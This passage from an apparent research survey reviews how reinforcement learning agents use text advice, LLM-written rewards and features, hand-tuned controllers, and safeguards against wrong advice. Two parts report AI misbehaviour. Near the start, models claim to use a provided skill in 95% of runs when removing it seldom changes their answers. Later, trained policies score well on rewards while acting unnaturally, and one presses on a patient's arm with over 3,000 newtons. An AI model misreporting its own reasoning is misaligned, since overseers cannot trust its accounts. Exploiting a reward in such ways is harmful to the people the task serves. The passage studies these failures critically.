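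Asking a model whether it used the text is a poor substitute for these controls. In the logic experiment, the models reported using the skill in 95% of runs, but removing it changed the answer in only about a third. Removing it was no more likely to change the answer in runs where they reported using it than in the rest. Similarly, *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long workplace handbook, reports failures in which agents found the relevant section, quoted it and then acted against it.

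### Rules that contradict common knowledge

Renaming things is often not enough to rule out prior knowledge. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses by changing the symbols and leaving out the name. It also used an equivalent game about choosing numbers, with 5 added to every number. The models played about as well as before, and their written reasoning showed that they often recognised the game from its rules. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that invented words improved ChatGPT's performance more often than they hurt it, possibly because they weakened misleading associations. Counterintuitive instructions in ordinary words lowered the share of steps that ChatGPT got exactly right from more than 20% or 30% to 10–20% in most settings.

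Changing the content is a stricter test. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have, including the laws of a fictional country, altered technical manuals and rules for new games. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the document. When ten models were given the document, they solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Nearly all of this success must have come from the text. The models still failed most tasks, often because they ignored part of the document. GPT-5.1 is now well behind the best models, so current models would probably do better.

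Short, explicit rules are much easier to follow. In *Absurd World* (2026), Albright, Muktadir and colleagues gave models descriptions of penalty shoot-outs with strange rules, such as a miss scoring a point or the lowest score winning. Models that reason at length before answering named the right winner every time, and other models about 90% of the time. The task required only counting, so a model had to keep track of the strange rule only briefly.

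The closest test of an agent that must act on such rules uses Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks of text on the grid. Walls are solid when the blocks read "wall is stop", but the player can rearrange the blocks to read "wall is you" and control the walls. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built levels whose rules agreed with common sense, levels whose rules contradicted it (such as "lava is safe"), and levels where the rules had to change during play. The table shows the share of levels each player solved.

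| Player | Familiar rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 96% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to play | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to play | 69% | 31% | 30% |

These figures don't measure how often an agent followed the text, because an agent can accept that lava is safe and still fail to find a route. The contradictory levels may also be harder in other ways, since people did worse on them too. But people lost 13 percentage points and the models that chose moves lost 44 to 49, so difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the models' drop.

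Xu and colleagues also measured the conflict more directly in smaller models. They subtracted the probability of the move that fitted common sense from the probability of the move that fitted the stated rule. The result for Llama-3-70B was −0.18, so the model favoured common sense over the rule, and more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did. When the researchers wrote the same rule as code, the result was +0.29. The code had the same meaning but probably fewer everyday associations. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), also found that models often fell back on stored knowledge when the prompt contradicted it.

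Newer models still have trouble with contradictions, at least when they must work out the rule for themselves. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, a few measurements from a simulated system and asked for the law behind them. On average, the models found the exact formula 58.6% of the time for classic scientific laws, but never for altered versions. Prior knowledge may not be the whole reason, since the altered formulas may also be harder to find. The success rate also fell, from 21.3% to 8.9%, when the researchers altered laws from papers published after the models' training, which the models couldn't have memorised.

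Training can make a policy depend more on its text. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a level and write a program for its rules, which a separate planner then used to choose moves. With ordinary fine-tuning, the system solved 60% of the levels with contradictory rules. They then trained the model on pairs of examples with the same grid but opposite rules, such as "wall is stop" and "wall is pass", which raised the figure to 76%. The gain on levels with familiar rules was smaller, from 89% to 93%. The model can't work out the right answer in such a pair from the wall's appearance, so it has to use the rule. RTFM's changing rules serve the same purpose.

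## How does text compare with hand-engineered knowledge?

A scrambled-text control can show that a system uses the meaning of its text, but not that text was a good way to supply the knowledge. An engineer could have encoded the same facts as a reward, a feature or a controller, so researchers also need to compare text with those encodings.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of text with hand-engineered knowledge should give the system the same information in both forms. For example, "Fetch the key before you go to the door" corresponds to a bonus for picking up the key first. If the engineer also adds a penalty for toggling empty squares, the engineered version contains a second piece of advice, which may be why it does better.

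Both forms also need equal tuning, because training settings that suit one reward can make another look bad. The comparison should count human hours, queries to a language model and environment steps, including the steps used to test rejected versions. If someone picks a reward from 50 candidates after testing each for a million steps, and then trains the final policy for another million, the total is 51 million steps.

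*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper about teams of agents, proposes a similar test. The test would compare published expert rewards with rewards that a language model writes from a task description, using ten training runs per condition and recording human hours and model calls. The paper predicts that language models will cut design time about tenfold, but it has no results yet.

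Most experiments with text don't compare it with hand-engineered knowledge. Goyal and colleagues compared language rewards with no extra rewards, and Narasimhan and colleagues compared descriptions with no descriptions. The Civilization II experiments included a hand-written player, but only as the opponent, so no version of the learner could use an engineer's strategy. These comparisons show that text is better than no help, but a simple hand-written bonus might also help. Most of the direct comparisons test rewards, because many benchmarks come with an expert-written reward function.

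### Rewards written by experts and by GPT-4

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to opening a bottle with two robotic hands. They compared these with the rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written. GPT-4 received a short description of each task and the source code that defines what the robot observes, without the expert's reward. The system then repeated three steps:

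1. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as Python functions.
2. The system trained a policy on each working candidate and measured how well it did the task.
3. GPT-4 received the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and used these to write 16 new candidates.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

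The 83% appears to include ties. Eureka matched or beat the expert on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The 52% depends on a normalised score:

score = (result − S) / |H − S|

Here H is the result with the expert's reward, and S is the result when the learner trains directly on the measure of success. If S is 2, H is 6 and Eureka's result is 8, then Eureka's score is 1.5. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because Eureka's advantage on a few tasks was extreme.

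The experts had an advantage in tuning, since the training settings were ones that made their rewards work well. But Eureka benefited from searching through 400 candidate rewards per task (five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round), and each one that ran needed its own training run. The experts presumably used trial and error too, but the paper has no count of their attempts.

This search was essential to the result. Eureka's first-round rewards did worse on average than the experts' and overtook them only in later rounds. Writing 32 candidates at once also worked less well than two rounds of 16. The result therefore shows that a task description plus hundreds of training runs can beat an expert's finished reward, but not that the description alone can.

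Most of the descriptions also contain little advice. "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" only sets a goal, so the knowledge of how to reward running came from GPT-4 and the search. (One exception is a task in which one hand passes an object to another. Its description explains that the first hand has to throw the object.)

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied much less on search. GPT-4 wrote reward code from an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", and the system ran the code to find errors, which cut the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. But engineers first had to describe the robot and its objects as Python classes and supply useful functions, such as those for calculating distances.

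Judged by success rate and learning speed, these rewards did about as well as the experts' or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, including four where they did better. As with Eureka, the researchers had chosen training settings that suited the experts' rewards. These results are better evidence of what a language model can write without hundreds of trials, though some versions had help from an expert-written reward for a similar task.

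People could then improve the rewards by commenting on videos of the robot. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% for rewards that had started from an expert-written example. Comments helped less when the first version of the reward was poor. The commenters were the researchers, although they looked only at the videos and learning curves. Every round required another training run.

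### Later tests of language-model rewards

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison using Eureka with GPT-5. They also tested their own system, RDA, in which a model watches videos of the trained policy and describes what went wrong, such as a robot leaning on a box when it should be pushing with both hands. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how well each policy's behaviour matched the instruction. This rating is labelled "alignment" in the table.

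| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written by experts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Both systems clearly beat the experts' rewards, but again with far more training. On the tabletop tasks, each search tested 20 rewards for 50 million steps apiece, or a billion steps in all. On two tasks where Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round, RDA's success rate was 1.0 with eight candidates and 0.20 with one.

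The humanoid alignment scores are also unfair to the experts. That benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. One instruction requires the robot to stay in contact with a package while pushing it, which the expert who wrote the original reward may never have intended.

Later papers provide less independent evidence about human experts than their number suggests. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) reused the human results from Eureka, so its comparison with people relies partly on the same experiment. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran Eureka but replaced GPT-4 with other models, partly because GPT-4 was expensive.

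*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automated methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on most of the benchmarks, and the other five were hard to rank. The study also tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped. One was to keep the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward. Many of the refinements since Eureka may therefore add little.

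Experts still do better on some tasks. *PCGRLLM* (2025) trained agents to design game levels. Human-written rewards worked better when a level had to meet several conditions at once, while rewards written by a language model worked better when the requirements were mainly about the layout.

### Features written by a language model

An engineer can also help a learner by adding useful quantities to its input. In a maze, the coordinates of the agent and the target determine the distance between them, but the learner has to discover how to calculate it. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write code to calculate such quantities. Their system, LESR, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and of each number in the robot's observation, and GPT-4 wrote one function that calculates new quantities and another that turns them into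 an extra reward.

LESR tried several versions in short training runs and reported the results to GPT-4, which revised its code. This feedback included the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the reward can change between similar states:

L = max |r₁ − r₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The maximum is over pairs of states x₁ and x₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂. A low L means similar states have similar rewards, which should make the rewards easier for a network to learn. For a simulated four-legged robot, L fell from 560 with the original observations to 168 with GPT-4's features. But the drop is hard to interpret because L depends on the units. Multiplying every feature by ten would divide L by ten without adding any information.

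The training results are clearer. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, received the task's ordinary reward and observations. The table shows how much each addition improved on TD3 after a million steps. The robot-arm, hand and maze tasks use success rates, so their improvements are in percentage points.

| Addition to TD3 | Five movement tasks | Six arm, hand and maze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New features only | +24% | +8 points |
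| Extra reward only | +21% | +6 points |
| Both | +29% | +30 points |
| Eureka's reward | −2% | +8 points |

A few tasks account for much of these averages. Without Swimmer, where the return nearly doubled, the 29% average falls to 13%. On FetchPush, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, the extra reward alone made no difference, but the features alone raised the success rate from 7% to 78%, and the two together raised it to 91%.

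Syed's features for the key-and-door tasks helped much less, because they repeated facts the agent could already see. LESR's features are also calculated from what the robot observes, but they give the network results it would otherwise have to learn to calculate. Whether a feature helps may depend on how hard that calculation is to learn.

LESR's million steps don't include the short training runs used to choose the features. When the researchers gave the finished functions to two other learning algorithms, both improved, so one search can serve several learners.

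LESR's main comparison doesn't include features written by a human engineer. Anyone who understands the maze could add distance to the target as a feature in one line of code. The results show that a language model can write useful features, but not that they are better or cheaper than an engineer's.

The Eureka results in the same table are a more direct test of hand-written knowledge. On the movement tasks, TD3 trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. Eureka did better on three of the five tasks and worse on two, including the four-legged robot, where it scored 27% lower. These results are much less favourable than the original Eureka results, probably in part because the hand-written reward was also the measure of performance.

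### What a hand-tuned controller achieves without text

Many machines already have a working controller, which is a form of expert knowledge without any text. A common type is the PID controller. If e is the gap between the target and the current value, such as a water level, it sets the control signal to

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the numbers K₁, K₂ and K₃.

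Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, studied learners that can ask such a controller what it would do at any moment. In their own method, EDGE, the learner chooses at every step between the controller's action and its own. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and EDGE combines their estimates cautiously:

V = lowest estimate − κ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

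It then follows the controller with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_controller − V_learner)/τ))

κ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an action, and τ sets how strongly the choice favors the action with the higher V. Suppose two networks value the controller's action at 9 and 10 and the learner's at 6 and 12. The averages are nearly equal, at 9.5 and 9. But with κ at 0.5, V is 8.5 for the controller and 3 for the learner, so with τ at 5, EDGE follows the controller 75% of the time. The learner trains on the result of whichever action EDGE takes, so it can eventually do better than the controller.

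The researchers compared EDGE with four other ways of using the controller and with SAC, the same learning algorithm without a controller. Every method had the same number of tuning trials and a million steps per training run.

| Task | Controller alone | Learner alone | EDGE | Best guided learner | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying in a circle | 4,766 | −6,099 | 9,409 | 9,651 | 10,000 |
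| Running cheetah | 291 | 667 | 751 | 818 | 1,000 |
| Glass furnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,416 | 5,424 | 5,760 |
| Four connected water tanks | 246 | 243 | 243 | 250 | 500 |

The controller was most useful for the aircraft. The unaided learner did terribly in this task, where a mistake can end in a crash. The controller could fly but couldn't follow a circle well, because its fixed settings suit a steady heading and the right heading on a circle keeps changing. With the controller as a guide, EDGE nearly doubled its score. The cheetah's controller also left plenty of room for improvement, because it repeats a fixed rhythm without reacting to the animal's movements. Guidance raised the learner's score there by 11% to 23%, depending on the method.

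On the water tanks, the learners did little or no better than the controller. On the furnace, every learner beat the controller by about 25%, including the one that had no access to it. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that the controller is enough for both, but their furnace results show only that the learners didn't need it for training, which doesn't make it good enough to use alone.

Results also depended on how the learner used the controller. Residual SAC always adds a limited correction to the controller's action. This made it competent on the water tanks from the first test, but on the aircraft it scored 3,211, below the controller itself, because the correction was too small to fix the controller's errors.

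Berthelot and colleagues say they aren't specialists in controller design and tuned the controllers with modest budgets. They expect that a specialist with more time would do better on every task. These results therefore show that a learner can surpass a plausible controller, but not that it can surpass the best one an expert could build.

Even modest tuning can take many trials. An automatic search set the 13 numbers in the cheetah's controller. Going by its stated settings, the search tested roughly 2,000 candidates, each for eight episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 16 million steps in total. One training run for the learner took a million steps, so a comparison that ignored the controller's tuning would leave out most of the steps used.

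On the aircraft task, a hand-built guide turned a failing learner into one that came close to the maximum score. That result sets a demanding standard for advice in words, which these experiments did not test.

### Labour and precision

A controller specifies exactly how far to open a valve, whereas the advice "open the valve further when the water is low" gives only the direction, and someone or something still has to find K₁. An engineer can also check the controller's response to any reading before connecting it to a machine. However, the controller's numbers suit a particular machine, and a different one may need retuning.

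Text takes much less work for each new task once the system can connect words to the environment. As an invented example, suppose engineers need five hours to write each reward by hand. With text, they first spend 20 hours describing the environment in code, as Text2Reward requires, and then one hour per task phrasing a request and checking the language model's version. Text takes less total time from the sixth task onwards. Neither Eureka nor Text2Reward reports measured hours.

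A plain-language request takes less work to write than hand-engineered knowledge, but it is often vague. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, they didn't specify which way up, and someone had to add this after watching the result. A request to open a cabinet similarly doesn't specify whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door.

Text can also be wrong. Eureka's official task description for DoorOpenInward gives the goal as closing an open door, although the task's name and success test both require the door to be open. A search that measures success can recover from such a mistake, but a system that translates the description only once cannot detect it.

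*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can't determine what counts as good performance without human input. Someone had to write the test of success by hand for every task, so even the automated methods depend on precise human work.

### Turning text into code that an engineer can check

A language model can combine the two approaches by turning a request into code that an engineer can read and correct. RLang rules allow this for policies, and Eureka, Text2Reward and LESR do it for rewards and features. For the humanoid pushing a package, RDA revised its reward so that

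pushing reward = forward progress × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

An engineer can see from this line that pushing with one hand earns no reward. If the contact values are 0.8 and 0, the reward is zero however fast the package moves. The requirement to use both hands would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

It is less clear whether a person or a language model should write the first version of the reward. *PCGRLLM* suggests that the language model should draft it and a person should adjust the balance between goals. Ma and colleagues had success with the reverse, starting Eureka from an expert's reward. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the expert's reward and the one Eureka wrote on its own. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. The findings may differ because Eureka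 could test many combinations by training policies, while a person with little computing power has to rely on judgement.

Testing can also use far fewer resources if the language model writes the controller itself rather than a reward. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) does this for robot arms, and each call to the model needs only one trial instead of a full training run. The tradeoff, according to the paper, is that the best results will be worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

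Reading a reward function's code does not guarantee good behaviour, even if an expert wrote it. Most of these rewards also lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so they can change which policy is best. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available hand-written reward for walking or crawling, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. On a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

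An engineer can look for some of these faults before any training. In the same study, two simple programs, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as highly on the humanoid rewards as the trained policies did. CARD, an earlier method, checks whether a new reward ranks recordings of successful attempts above failed ones. Both checks work equally well on rewards from experts and from language models, and they require far less computation than training a policy.

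## What happens when the advice is wrong?

An engineer who reads a rule or a reward before training can catch some mistakes, but the rest reach the learner. Whether the learner recovers depends on the kind of mistake and on where the advice enters the system.

### Four faults

Advice can be false, such as "the blue key opens the red door" when it doesn't. It can be right in some states and wrong in others. It can be too vague to identify an action. The system can also misread correct advice.

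Wrong advice gives the learner a wrong number or a wrong restriction. If the advice only sets a starting value, experience can correct it, because real results gradually replace that value. A mistaken permanent bonus is harder to correct, because more experience may only make the learner better at collecting it. A rule that blocks a useful action is worst, because the learner never tries the action and so never sees evidence that the rule is wrong.

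Even among errors in starting values, some last longer than others. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, one worth 0.5 and the other 0.2. Its estimates are correct except where advice has changed them. It corrects an estimate by a tenth of the gap after each try, and it explores at random 5% of the time. If false praise raises the worse action's estimate to 1, the learner keeps choosing that action, and the estimate falls below 0.5 after ten tries. If a false warning instead lowers the better action's estimate to 0, the learner tries that action only when it explores, about once in 40 visits. It needs five tries to correct the mistake, which takes about 200 visits. False warnings are therefore harder to correct than false praise, although ten tries of an overrated action may be far too many if a single one can do serious harm.

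Advice that is right only in some states usually has a condition that is too broad. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) found an example in a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach the top level. They advised the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the value of going up. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again.

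The loop arises because Q-learning passes value backwards. Suppose the advice inflates the value of climbing to 1, and the best move from the platform above is really worth 0.6. With γ at 0.9, stepping back onto the ladder seems to be worth 0.9, so the agent goes back. Experience would normally lower the inflated value. But each time the agent takes the advised action, the paper's update rule sets that action's value a small margin above all the others, which restores the error. By the researchers' own measure, the lasting damage was limited. The final policy still followed all three reference rules when the agent had only this advice, and two of them when it also had shaping rewards.

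Vague advice such as "Be careful near the door" doesn't identify an action, so either a translator guesses one or the learner finds it by trial and error. *elsciRL* (2025) reports a case in a simple maze. A language model produced valid instructions that gave no exact positions, and the system matched them to likely states. The Q-learning agent could then get stuck at the short-term objective and never reach the goal.

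Misread advice gives the learner the same wrong numbers as false advice would, so the learner can't distinguish the two errors, although they need different remedies. More experience may correct the policy for one task, but the system will still misread the same word in the next document. A person who compares the original sentence with the translated rule can correct the reading for every later task. If the system rates advisers by results, a good adviser will also lose influence because the system misread the advice.

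### Spoiling good advice one skill at a time

Kadkol and Wong ran the most controlled test of flawed advice. They started with Claude Sonnet 5.5's optimal RLang policy for the key-and-door task, because the policies it wrote for the agent's limited view had too many interacting rules to trace a failure to one cause. They chose five of the optimal policy's eight sub-skills (finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it and finding the box) and replaced them with random actions, first one at a time and then in pairs.

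The first method, a warm start that imitates the advice, trains the Q-network on the advice policy's successful episodes, so the network learns values only for actions the advice policy took.

The second method, value warmstart, keeps only an estimate of which situations are promising:

1. A network learns to imitate the advice policy from the agent's limited view.
2. The system runs this imitator and records the return that followed each observation, including in failed episodes.
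3. A second network learns to predict these returns, which gives a value V(o) for each observation o.
4. The Q-network starts with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

At first the agent has no preference among its actions. But if a step forward takes it from a situation worth 0.6 to one worth 0.7, the first update raises its estimate for stepping forward. The agent can use the advice to learn that an open door is a good sign without learning to open it the advised way.

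| Sub-skill replaced with random actions | Return of the advice policy by itself | Agent with value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar only near the end of training |

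The unaided DQN stayed near zero throughout, so even badly damaged advice was much better than none. Losing the ability to find the box hurt most, probably because the only reward comes from the box. An adviser that rarely gets there produces few successes, which leaves the agent little data for learning its value estimates. Among the pairs, damaging both the walk to the door and the search for the box was worst. The agent given this advice levelled off at about 0.6, with large differences between runs.

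With the first method, the agents' return in every variant fell to near zero between 500,000 and a million steps and recovered only partly. In the variant that spoiled both picking up the key and finding the box, it reached only about 0.2 by two million steps.

Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to new experience overwriting the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to compensate for the broken sub-skill. This can't fully explain it, because the collapse also happened when the advice was nearly intact. The advice policy that acted randomly in front of doors still opened them soon enough and scored 0.88. Copying itself may be the bigger problem. A network trained only on the advised actions has arbitrary value estimates for all the others, and the maximum in the Q-learning update can select one that is too high.

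The comparison also doesn't prove that ignoring the advised actions made value warmstart robust. That method also differs in that it learns from failed episodes and from complete returns.

Random actions are also a mild kind of error, because they are sometimes right and they add exploration. A false rule such as "drop the key before you open the door" would fail every time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about incomplete advice than about false advice.

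### Letting the influence of advice fade

The simplest safeguard is to reduce the influence of advice over time. Both of Kadkol and Wong's methods did this, because the agent followed the advice only when exploring and explored less as training went on. According to their stated settings, exploration stopped declining after 400,000 of the two million training steps. The first method collapsed soon afterwards, so its agents may have depended on the advice. Value warmstart used the same schedule without collapsing, so the fading alone can't have caused the collapse.

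A fixed schedule withdraws good and bad advice at the same rate. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, instead set the influence of a language model's advice by how uncertain the model is. At each step, the model suggests an action eight times, each time with a random 10% of its units switched off. The entropy of the averaged suggestions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is H. The agent then acts according to

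π = (1 − H) × π_model + H × π_learner

If H is 0.2, the model assigns "move forward" a probability of 0.9, and the learner assigns it 0.3, the agent moves forward with probability 0.78.

The table shows how many of 1,000 training episodes succeeded in a key-and-door task.

| Treatment of the advice | 4×4 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Fades on a fixed schedule | 74.9% | 0.1% |
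| Used without measuring uncertainty this way | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Weighted by measured uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These experiments barely tested wrong advice, because the model rarely gave any. It had trained on the output of a shortest-path planner and matched the planner's choice 99% of the time. The agent's success rate over the whole of training was 99.9%, so it succeeded almost from the first episode. The model was therefore probably choosing most of the actions, and the learner contributed little. The result for fading is also odd, because the agent won only one episode on the larger grid even though, according to the paper, the model had full control at the start of that run. All the experiments used a single random seed.

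*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, which Bhatta and colleagues built on, also found that weighting by uncertainty beat a fixed schedule, with 45% more area under the reward curve. But the language model was overconfident in a smaller grid and performed worse there. The method's main weakness is that H depends only on the model's own uncertainty, so a model that is confident but wrong keeps control however badly the agent does, whereas a fixed schedule would eventually remove it.

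### Weighting advice by stated uncertainty

A human adviser can also state how sure they are. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, represent each piece of advice as an opinion with three parts, which add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. An adviser who is half sure that a square is a hole gives b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. If the policy currently gives an action leading to that square a probability p, their rule for combining the two simplifies to

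new p = p(b + u) / [1 − pd − (1 − p)b]

The system then rescales the probabilities of all the actions so that they add up to 1. With four possible actions, p starts at 0.25. The half-sure warning lowers it to 0.143, which becomes 0.16 after rescaling.

The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes, which the agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite corner. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* reports their newer results, from a 12-by-12 map. One researcher rated a tenth of the squares, and the system added those ratings to the policy before training. The middle column below applies the formula to a warning about a hole.

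| Stated uncertainty | Initial chance of stepping into the hole | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1,126 |
| No advice | 0.25 | 698 |

At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the gains over no advice were no longer statistically significant. In one case, a program rated only the holes and the goal, at an uncertainty of 0.8, and the agent succeeded 524 times, fewer than with no advice.

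The adviser knew the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty artificially. The table therefore shows how much an agent loses when a well-informed adviser sounds unsure. The experiments don't show how much stated uncertainty protects an agent from false ratings, because nobody gave any.

Under the formula, the protection would fail if a warning carried no uncertainty, because the probability of the action would be set to zero. The agent would then never try the action, so it couldn't discover that the warning was false. An adviser who might be wrong should therefore never claim complete certainty, but people often misjudge how sure they ought to be. Dagenais and David suggest calculating uncertainty from something measurable, such as the distance between the adviser and the square being rated. In their 2024 experiments, two people each rated a tenth of the map, one from the starting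 corner and one from the goal, and ratings of more distant squares counted for less. The agent succeeded about 7,550 times, compared with about 610 without advice.

### Asking only when the policy is unsure

If the learner receives advice only when it asks, wrong advice has fewer chances to do harm, and the expert spends less time advising. The learner can use the entropy of its own policy to decide when to ask. With four options, a policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94 nats, while a policy with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 nats. A learner that asks when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would ask in the first case but not in the second.

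After their trouble with the ladder rule, Golivand and colleagues had the agent ask the expert about the state where its policy was least certain, up to three times in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest, a submarine game. The expert could also state the condition behind the advice. In Seaquest, the advice to go up applies when oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. After 300,000 steps, the average return in Seaquest was 110 when the advice included its condition and 40 when it didn't. In Kangaroo the difference was small, 55 with the condition and 51 without. Stating the condition addresses the problem of advice that is right only in some states, and it lets the agent reuse one answer in many situations.

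*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) varied the quality of the expert. The learners had to choose a correct label for each item in a large data set. When entropy exceeded a threshold, a simulated expert either recommended a label, which the learner always accepted, or penalised the learner for choosing a different one. The expert was right with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and otherwise responded at random. Learners that asked for feedback in fewer than 30% of rounds outperformed those without it.

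In experiments by Seraj and colleagues, more accurate experts did not always produce better results. On one data set, a PPO learner that followed recommendations had a regret of 111 with an expert who was right 20% of the time, 175 with one who was right 60% of the time and 137 at 80%. On another, the expert's accuracy made almost no difference. They suggest that the learner explores too little when recommendations are accurate, while random mistakes make it try more labels. This finding is little reassurance about bad experts, because a real expert with a mistaken belief tends to repeat the same mistake, which adds no exploration.

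Asking for help only when unsure also doesn't protect a learner that is confidently wrong. The policy that gives one option a probability of 0.97 doesn't ask, even if that option is the worst of the four. False advice can cause this problem by making the policy more certain, which prevents the questions that might have exposed the advice as false.

### Learning which adviser to trust

When several advisers disagree, a learner can use results to find out whom to follow. This needs less information than the earlier analysis of Thompson sampling, in which the learner had to know how often a report was right. The standard algorithm is EXP4, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It applies to bandit problems, such as choosing one of K drugs for each of T patients with recommendations from N advisers. Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues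 (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, describe a version that amounts to these steps for each patient:

1. The learner draws an adviser at random, in proportion to the advisers' weights, which start out equal. It gives the drug that this adviser recommends.
2. It observes the loss, for example 1 if the patient doesn't recover and 0 otherwise.
3. It charges the loss to every adviser who recommended that drug, after dividing it by the probability that the learner would give the drug.
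4. It multiplies each adviser's weight by exp(−η × charge), where η sets the speed of learning.

Suppose two advisers recommend drug one and a third recommends drug two. With equal weights, the learner gives drug two with probability 1/3. If it gives drug two and the patient doesn't recover, the learner divides the loss of 1 by that probability, so the third adviser's estimated loss is 3. With a learning rate η of 0.1, that adviser's weight falls by about 26%. The division makes up for how rarely the learner tests unpopular recommendations, so each adviser's average estimated loss matches their true average loss.

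Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of EXP4, compared with the best single adviser, is at most of order

√(T · K · ln N)

The regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs and any recommendations, including deliberately bad ones. With eight drugs and 1,000 patients, the bound is about 136 for ten advisers and 235 for a thousand, ignoring a constant factor. Adding 990 bad advisers therefore less than doubles it. The regret per patient shrinks as the number of patients grows, so the learner's average result approaches that of the best adviser.

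EXP4's guarantee is relative to its best adviser, so its decisions can still be poor when every adviser is poor. If the best of ten advisers always chooses a drug that cures 50% of patients when another cures 60%, EXP4 can match that adviser and still cure an average of 100 fewer patients per 1,000 than the better drug would. A partial remedy is to add eight artificial advisers, one for each drug, that always recommend their assigned drug. The guarantee then also covers the best single drug, and the bound rises by only about 12%.

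EXP4 also doesn't guarantee finding the best adviser for each kind of case, because it keeps only one weight per adviser. One specialist may be best for children and another for adults. Engineers could add every combination of an adviser for children and an adviser for adults, but they would have to know in advance that age is what matters. With ten advisers, that makes 100 combinations and raises the bound by about 41%.

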